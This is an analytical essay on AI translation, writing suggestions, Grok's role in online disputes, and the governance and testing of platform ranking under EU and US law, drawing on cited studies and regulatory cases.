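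Ranking can make Aoki's problem much worse by showing foreigners a disproportionate share of hostile posts. If 1 percent of a country's posts are hostile and each gets 20 times as many foreign views as an ordinary post, hostile posts make up about 17 percent of what foreigners see (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.99)). These figures are invented, but X did use Grok to both translate and recommend foreign posts, and Musk wrote on 29 March that this was starting to work. Mendès France (2026) argues in *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne* that this gives far-right influencers a worldwide audience. His example is a French entrepreneur whose French posts drew replies from Musk.

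All of this evidence comes from individual cases. View counts show that the friendly posts were widely seen, but not whether they changed anyone's opinion of Japan, and nobody can tell from a few quarrels whether hostility rose overall. Automatic translation did give both friendly and hostile posts readers they would not otherwise have had. Other platforms are following X. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Threads tests automatic post translations* that Meta's Threads is testing automatic translation of Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts for its American users.

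### Whether the writer agreed to a foreign audience

The effort of reading the posts kept most foreigners away, and people wrote with that in mind. An operator can correctly point out that the posts were public, and that any foreigner who read Japanese or pressed the button could already understand them. But Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, explains why the effort still matters. She argued that privacy depends on whether information flows in keeping with the norms of the setting where people shared it, so moving it elsewhere can wrong them even if it was never secret.

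The student with religious doubts might write about them in English because the older relatives in Kerala read only Malayalam. Automatic translation would let those relatives read what the student wrote, even if the student's privacy settings stayed the same.

A consent requirement shouldn't let writers block every foreign reader, though. Someone who posts abuse about immigrants has a weak claim to stop immigrants from reading it. *X's auto-translation feature exposes Japan's wartime denialism to the world* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, welcomed the feature for revealing Japanese posts that deny wartime atrocities. The outlet has a political interest in presenting such posts as typical of Japan, but descendants of the victims have good reason to want to know about them.

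X's translation controls are for readers, who can tap "Show original" or turn off automatic translation, though only one language at a time (PiunikaWeb, 2026). A control for writers could stop the platform from automatically translating a post and recommending it abroad, while still letting readers translate it by hand. If automatic translation and recommendation abroad were off by default, many friendly posts would never reach foreign readers, because few writers would think to change the setting for a story about bacon. The platform could instead ask writers for permission when a post begins to spread in another language. Some foreigners would already have seen the post by then, so for sensitive subjects the platform should ask before translating.

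### Translation on request at Xiaohongshu

In January 2025, more than three million English-speaking users joined Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping app also known as RedNote, because they feared a TikTok ban in the United States. By 13 January it was the most downloaded app in Apple's US store. It quickly needed a way to translate posts, and on 18 January it added translation by a language model. Readers could tap a "translate" option next to a foreign post.

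He (2026), in *Machine Translation in the Wild*, analysed 6,723 comments under the company's 11 announcements of the translation feature. Two language models classified each comment, and the analysis kept the 67 percent on which they agreed. Of the 3,045 comments that expressed an opinion, 78 percent were positive. Opinions were 80.5 percent positive for translating posts and comments but only 58.3 percent positive for private messages, where users had to press and hold the text to see the option. People who comment on a company's announcements may be more enthusiastic than most users, so these figures are better for comparing parts of the feature than for judging overall satisfaction.

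People most often tested the translator with ordinary language, usually just a greeting, a single word or a name. Others tried puzzles such as Morse code, fans' abbreviations and internet slang. They already knew what these meant, so they could tell when the translator succeeded, and were often impressed. Few tried long sentences or a real exchange. He warns that these successes could lead people to trust translations they cannot check. Earlier research that He cites found that the feature helped people follow conversations but struggled with humour, memes and metaphor.

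The button can't be credited for the warmer reception, because the situations were too different. The newcomers had chosen to join a Chinese app, and many Chinese users knew that foreigners were arriving, whereas X brought foreign readers to people who hadn't sought them. The button does have the definite advantage that anyone who taps "translate" knows the text is a translation, while Unseen Japan observes that many readers on X don't realise this. Labelling every automatic translation would help, but with either a label or a button, readers still can't tell which words are wrong.

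### Writing suggestions that change the writer's style

Translation can also influence how people write the original text. Unseen Japan cites an article advising Japanese writers to spell out subjects and objects so that AI makes fewer mistakes. Writing assistants affect style more directly, by suggesting the next few words as someone types.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone completed four writing tasks in English, each of at least 50 words. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity or public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key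 or ignore.

To measure how alike two essays were, the researchers converted each one into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and style. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same task was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. These scores compare lists of numbers that represent the essays. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common by this measure.

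That rise alone doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so the researchers compared Indians who used AI with Americans who didn't, and Americans who used it with Indians who didn't. Compared with when neither group used AI, similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had the suggestions and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. This supports a small shift towards American style. The statistical tests overstate how certain it is, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when the same 118 people wrote them all.

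Suggestions also made it harder for a simple program to guess whether an essay's author was Indian or American. Its accuracy was 90.6 percent without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the emails, which rarely mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Differences in tone and phrasing therefore seem to have shrunk too, and grammar corrections did not explain the change.

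The essays written with AI lost some cultural detail. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and setting off firecrackers. An essay written with AI called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any holiday. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas as the first festival and either pizza or sushi as the first food. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, but it was the choice in three essays written with AI.

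The finding about efficiency is weaker than the paper's summary implies. AI suggestions cut the average time per task by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Indians saved less time only when measured per accepted suggestion. They accepted 25 percent of suggestions, compared with 19 percent for Americans, and AI supplied 53 percent of their text, compared with 42 percent for Americans. The researchers attribute the smaller saving per suggestion to the extra editing Indians had to do to make the suggestions fit. Alternatively, people who accept many suggestions may accept more that save them little time.

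GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its successors may behave differently. Audits still find that newer models lean towards self-expression, but these audits mostly test opinions and advice, so they can't replace repeating this experiment, which a platform could do with its current model and its own users. The platform could also ask people for writing samples so that suggestions follow their style, as the researchers propose. In the meantime, an assistant that waits to be asked for help would leave more of the first draft to the writer.

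### Grok as a judge of public disputes

On X, people can also ask Grok to comment on an argument by mentioning it in a post. In *Grok in the Wild*, presented at a 2026 conference on social media research, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues studied 41,735 of these exchanges in English from August to November 2025. A language model assigned each exchange a role, and its labels agreed well with human coders' labels on a test sample.

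| Grok's role | What happens | Share of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Someone asks for information | 34.6% |
| Advocate | Someone wants support for their side | 19.4% |
| Adversary | Grok disagrees with someone, who often argues back | 12.2% |
| Truth arbiter | Grok decides whether a disputed claim is true | 11.2% |

The last three roles all involve disputes and make up 42.8 percent of the exchanges. Earlier studies of private chatbots found much less dispute-related use. The presence of an audience probably explains part of the difference, since Grok's support is more useful when an opponent can see it.

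Some of the users' questions had factual answers, such as whether a politician had died. Others, such as how far colonialism had harmed Africans, mixed facts with values. Historians can count deaths and stolen land, but the answer also depends on what counts as harm and what to compare it with. A short verdict can make this kind of value judgment look like a fact.

The person who summons Grok also frames the question. One user asked it to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why the saying applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. The people under discussion had no part in choosing the question, unlike when an AI drafts a group statement from every member's opinion. Still, Mei and colleagues saw little of the excessive agreement common in chatbots, and Grok often defended an answer that its questioner disliked.

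Users accused Grok of serving Musk, the mainstream media or the political left. Complaints from several sides don't prove that a judge is impartial, since it may be biased in different directions on different subjects. Mei and colleagues didn't measure how accurate or even-handed Grok's answers were. They point out that X sets the policy Grok follows, so people who treat it as an independent judge misunderstand its position.

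Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. A typical verdict therefore reaches few people outside the quarrel. But people called on Grok more than 7.1 million times in the last week of August 2025, so even a small, consistent bias would affect many disputes.

The sample was in English, so it can't show how Grok handles arguments across languages. Since April 2026, Grok has also translated the posts that people argue about. If its translation adds an insult that wasn't in the original and the offended reader asks Grok to judge the writer, its verdict may repeat the mistake. When people argue in different languages, a platform should have the judging model work from the original post and quote the words its verdict depends on, so that a bilingual reader can check them.

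### Whose agent the mediator is

An agent, in the ordinary sense, acts on someone's behalf, but a translator between two people who want different things can't fully serve both. The devout reader's reply could reach the student in three forms.

| Priority | What the student reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the sender | "Only a fool asks strangers about God. Talk to your grandmother." | The insult hurts and distracts from the advice |
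| Service to the reader | "It might be better to talk to your grandmother about this." | The student doesn't learn that the writer is hostile |
| Disclosure to both | "Talk to your grandmother", with a note to both people that the software has hidden an insult, and the full translation one tap away | People may ignore the note or open the insult anyway |

The best argument for faithful translation is that people can protect themselves only if they know what others have said to them. Similarly, professional codes generally require court interpreters to keep insults and obscenities, because a judge needs to know what the witness actually said. On a platform, softening a message is most dangerous when the message is a threat. "Your grandmother should hear about this," sent to a student, could be a threat to expose them, and a translator that aims for courtesy might turn it into friendly advice.

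A faithful translation has to convey what the writer meant, including any contempt, and this sometimes requires departing from the literal words. Making a prayer that addresses God as *tū* sound disrespectful would misrepresent the writer. So would translating "shaheed" as "martyr" when someone is mourning the victim of an accident. The software can only infer what the writer meant, so when two readings are plausible and one is offensive, it should show both.

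The case for serving the reader is that nobody has to listen to abuse. A student who asks the software to remove insults is using a personal filter, and the sender has no right to make the student read them. But the sender can object to the software attributing to them words they didn't write. If it rewrites a devout user's message as "It might be better to talk to your grandmother," the student might thank that user for their kindness or confide in them further. Hiding part of a message and saying so respects both claims better than rewriting it under the sender's name.

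At a minimum, the platform should therefore tell readers that a text is a translation and whether the software has left anything out. It should also show senders what the reader saw and let them correct it. Translating the text back into the sender's language can reveal gross errors but may miss subtler ones. For example, translating from English back into Hindi could restore an *āp* that the English never conveyed.

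Notices also shift responsibility. Nikkei Asia's *Automatically generated content policy* states that its automatic translations skip the usual editorial review and that the publisher accepts no liability for errors. This disclosure is honest, but it leaves the risk of errors with readers who can't check the translation and with anyone misquoted in it. A platform that translates posts without asking their writers has a stronger duty to correct mistakes, because the writers never accepted that risk.

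The platform's operator is a third party with interests of its own. If the platform selects the posts most likely to start a fight, because fights bring replies, even a perfect translator could serve the operator and harm both sender and reader. To fix this, the operator would have to change how it ranks posts, because better translation would only make the insults clearer.

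## Who controls the settings, and how to test the result

A platform that profits from quarrels has little reason to rank them lower, so how well an AI mediates also depends on who can change its settings. Users and communities may have strong moral claims to choose those settings, but anyone who controls them can misuse them.

### Who could hold the controls

A company can correct a fault for everyone at once and see how a change affects the whole platform. It can also change the ranking for its own benefit without telling anyone. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had altered the software to show Elon Musk's posts to far more people. Even a well-meaning company can overlook small groups. Reviglio (2025) observes in *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms* that platforms tend to test changes as if there were one "universal user".

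A government can make every platform protect people whom no company finds it profitable to protect. But it can also use value ranking to impose its own values. Leo set tradition to −0.5, so the joke about the priest scored 6 and the festival post −1. If a government ordered the platform to add 1.5 to everyone's weight for tradition, Leo's weight would become 1. The festival post would then score 8 and move above the joke, without anyone removing a post or moving Leo's slider.

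China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, but also to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". It is safer for a government to regulate disclosure, appeals and testing than to set the weights.

Communities often understand their members' jokes, insults and dangers better than a distant company or ministry does. But leaders who control how a group's posts are ranked can bury a critic's posts without openly banning anyone. Members should therefore be able to see the group's settings and switch to reading its posts in chronological order.

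User control works best for differences in taste. It can't change what other people see, and the settings can reveal a user's private views. For example, a parent who sees tradition set to −1 on a student's phone learns something about the student's values that the student may never have told anyone.

Outside providers can also control the settings, an arrangement often called middleware. On Bluesky, a social network that opened to everyone in 2024, anyone can build a feed. When a user opens it, the app gets a list of posts from the provider's server and displays them in that order. Users can also subscribe to moderation services that label posts, then choose whether to hide the labelled posts or show them with a warning. A minority can therefore run its own feed without first persuading the company. Blacksky, for example, provides feeds and moderation for Black users.

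However, a provider can learn which accounts open its feed. This puts users at risk if the feed is for people who doubt their religion. The provider could also sell places in the ranking or promote a political cause. It also depends on the platform's cooperation, which can end suddenly. Twitter banned independent apps in January 2023, including some that people had used for over a decade.

Reviglio calls a choice of providers "algorithmic plurality" and distinguishes it from pluralism, which concerns the variety of views that people encounter. Fifty feeds could all show their users the same opinions. It is also unclear whether many people would choose a feed, or whether small providers could compete with the platforms' highly tuned rankings. Outside feeds give dissatisfied groups a good way to get something better, but most users will probably still depend on the company's default.

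### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act mostly regulates how companies make decisions, not which values they choose. Article 14(4) of the text published by the Council of the EU requires companies to enforce their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for everyone's rights and legitimate interests. A company that removes a question about religious doubt because readers complained must therefore consider the asker's freedom of expression as well as the complaints.

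Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. Platforms don't have to offer more than one ranking, but if they do, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the feed. If the extra 1.5 points for tradition were among the most important criteria, the platform would have to disclose them, but only in its terms and conditions, which few people read.

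Authors get less protection against value ranking than against moderation. Under Article 17, a platform must give reasons when it demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its terms. That duty doesn't cover a post that ranks lower only because of the weights on values, so its author may never find out.

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms. Article 34 requires them to assess serious risks at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover recommender systems, discrimination and freedom of expression, and take account of regional and linguistic differences. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which may include changing the recommender.

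One of the listed risks is harm to "civic discourse", a phrase that officials could stretch to cover opinions they dislike. The Act limits this danger by requiring companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. In a crisis, the European Commission can demand action against a serious threat to public security or health, but the company still chooses the specific measures, and the demand lasts at most three months unless the Commission extends it.

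The best-known fines so far were not about ranking. Pingen's (2026) *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* explains that the December 2025 case concerned misleading blue checkmarks and poor transparency. In May 2026, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

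The Commission has also been investigating recommender systems since at least 2024, when it opened cases on whether TikTok, Facebook and Instagram's systems draw users into "rabbit holes" of similar content. In January 2026, it extended its investigation of X to look further at how the company manages the risks of its recommender systems (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission extended investigation into X regarding recommender systems risk management*). In February, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations (SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026)). MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission raised similar objections to Meta's apps in July.

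The case closest to the choice between stated values and clicks is the European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more users interact with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness or body image. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can reply before the final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue.

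If the finding stands, it will strengthen the case for letting explicit settings override clicks. But these cases are mainly about compulsive use and mental health, so they don't show how the Commission would treat a recommender that serves a religious or linguistic minority badly. The Commission's decisions are also hard to learn from. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission didn't publish the decision fining X, and the public could read it only because a US House committee released it.

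### What US law protects

US constitutional law gives more protection to the company's choices. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could moderate posts, partly because their governors accused the platforms of silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated curated feeds as expression. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* quotes the majority's conclusion that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

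A US state that ordered a platform to add points for tradition would therefore probably lose in court. A state that ordered platforms to show more posts from religious minorities might also lose if its only justification was a better balance of views. The ruling limits governments but gives users no right to an explanation or appeal when a company itself ranks their posts low.

The Court didn't decide whether the two laws were constitutional. It unanimously sent both cases back for more detailed analysis, according to Goldman (2024), who expected a final answer to take years. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* adds that a law with a different justification might survive even if it affected protected curation.

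The ruling also leaves open how far it protects automated feeds. Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown* notes that algorithmic curation that isn't expressive might be treated differently. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and don't apply the platform's own content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself if it lets an AI decide what counts as hateful.

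A company that chooses 19 values and publishes their weights therefore seems to have a stronger claim to protection than one that simply maximises viewing time, though courts haven't settled the question. This could matter if a US state copied the European demand that TikTok stop relying on viewing time, because that demand targets the kind of feed the majority did not rule on.

### How money and scale shaped WeNet

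Funders can also influence a system without changing its settings. WeNet was publicly funded and had no shareholders, yet according to Helm, the need for a new, scalable product repeatedly took priority over the project's stated aim of promoting diversity.

Most of the funding went into collecting and preparing data for the matching algorithms, which were supposed to be the main innovation. Helm compares the data and modelling to a cake, and public benefit, design and ethics to the cherries on top. Ethics was the last of the project's work packages. The ethics team was expected to supply concepts and guidelines but not usually to change the engineering.

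Participation fell from more than 40,000 surveyed students to a few hundred in the phone tracking and, by Helm's count, a few dozen on the app. Helm suggests that students welcomed the message about diversity but lost interest when the project focused on scalable solutions. That may be part of the explanation, but phone tracking and a long questionnaire would discourage many people whatever the project's aims, so the drop alone can't show which cause mattered most.

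There is more direct evidence of pressure from reviewers. During an interim evaluation, critics from the business community considered a complete alternative platform unreasonable and preferred components that existing platforms could absorb and scale up quickly. The team agreed that it didn't want WeNet to become an add-on, but its methods already favoured scale. Each site had too few users to train its own matching model, and Helm points out that a country like Paraguay would have too few potential customers for a private company to pay for one. A platform can therefore fail to serve local values even if everyone involved respects them.

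Other project members judge the pilots more favourably. Michael and colleagues write that the pilots engaged thousands of students and that users liked how the app connected them with people from other departments and cultures. Users found giving advice slightly more satisfying than receiving it. Outside the project, a Spanish charity with more than 1,800 volunteers tried the technology to help people with digital problems, and a Greek cooperative built an app with it to connect social entrepreneurs with investors. These projects suggest that a reusable component can serve local purposes, which weakens Helm's contrast between scale and diversity.

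Both accounts come from insiders, and both can be right. The thousands include students who took part in surveys or phone studies but never used the app, and people who stay long enough to fill in an exit survey are more likely to have enjoyed the app. Their approval is good evidence that the app helped some students, but it doesn't show why others left or never joined.

### Five tests for a finished system

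A large platform can make the same mistake if it judges itself by average satisfaction. Suppose 90 percent of its users belong to one group and 10 percent to another. In these invented results, every overall figure looks acceptable.

| What to measure | Large group | Small group | Overall | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askers who get a useful answer | 94% | 45% | 89% | The worst-served group falls further behind |
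| Appeals that reverse a removal | 8% | 60% | 8.5% | One language has far more reversals or far fewer appeals |
| Members who leave in a month | 2% | 15% | 3.3% | One community leaves much faster than others |
| Users who recognise the feed with their own settings | 80% | 50% | 77% | A group does no better than guessing |
| Challenges that change a rule | 44% | 0% | 40% | One group's challenges never succeed |

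The operator should agree on pass marks with members of both groups before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to call any result a success. Outsiders should also be able to check the figures. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for independent yearly audits, but these assess compliance with the Act, and a platform might comply while still failing some of these tests.

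An update can raise the overall rate of useful answers while lowering the rate for the small group. If the large group's rate rises to 97 percent and the small group's falls to 30 percent, the overall rate still increases from 89 to 90 percent. The operator should therefore compare each group's results before and after every major update. A small group's results can vary a lot by chance, so the operator may need several months of data. The operator should also count serious harms separately, because a thousand useful answers don't make up for exposing one doubter to a violent relative.

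Appeals are harder to interpret. The overall reversal rate in the table is low because the small group files only 10 of every 1,000 appeals. Six of those 10 succeed, which suggests that the software often misreads the group's language, but people may appeal only the clearest mistakes. A low reversal rate can also be misleading if appeal reviewers don't understand the language. Fluent speakers should therefore recheck a random sample of removals, along with some reported posts that the platform left up.

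Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly figures on complaints and reversals, but doesn't require companies to separate them by language. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation for each official EU language. Arabic and Malayalam aren't official EU languages, so an operator that wants to know how well it serves their speakers has to collect the figures on its own initiative.

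The overall departure rate can fall because the members with the worst experience have already left. Suppose a platform starts with 10,000 members, nobody joins, and the two groups keep leaving at the rates in the table. After six months, about 377 of the small group's 1,000 members remain, and the platform's monthly departure rate has fallen from 3.3 to 2.6 percent. An operator should compare communities over the same period and ask people why they are leaving, since some may have unrelated reasons, such as students who have finished their exams. It can define the communities by the groups people openly joined, which avoids inferring anyone's religion and the legal problems of doing so.

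An operator can test whether users recognise their own settings by repeating the experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, in which people chose between two feeds. The small group's members do about as well as guessing, which gives 50 percent, so their sliders apparently make no difference they can notice. The model may be misreading values in posts written in their language. A control can also be easy to recognise and still do too little. Chan reports that the Commission considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often the app recommends harmful content.

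An exclusion needs a stricter test. The operator can create test accounts that belong to an invented congregation, send questions that exclude that congregation, and count any delivery to those accounts as a failure. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. That isn't enough if users send 10,000 such questions a month, because a rate just under 1 percent could mean almost 100 exposures. The operator would need many more trials and a separate check, just before delivery, that blocks messages to excluded readers.

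The last test is whether a challenge can change a rule as well as reverse a single decision. In the table, 40 of 100 challenges succeed, but none of the 10 from the small group do. If each had a 40 percent chance, all 10 would fail only about 0.6 percent of the time. The small group's arguments might still have been weaker, so the operator should publish its reasons and let someone who didn't write the rule review them.

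Delay is another sign of failure. Meta began reviewing its rule on "shaheed" in 2020 but didn't agree to replace it until July 2024. Regular reporting doesn't guarantee change. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. An operator should set a deadline for answering each challenge and repeat the other four tests after changing a rule.

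A rule can also be too easy to change. If 500 members of the large group send identical complaints about a rule that protects the small group, the operator should count them as one argument. The operator can check past decisions to see whether rules changed because of the reasons people gave or only because many people complained.
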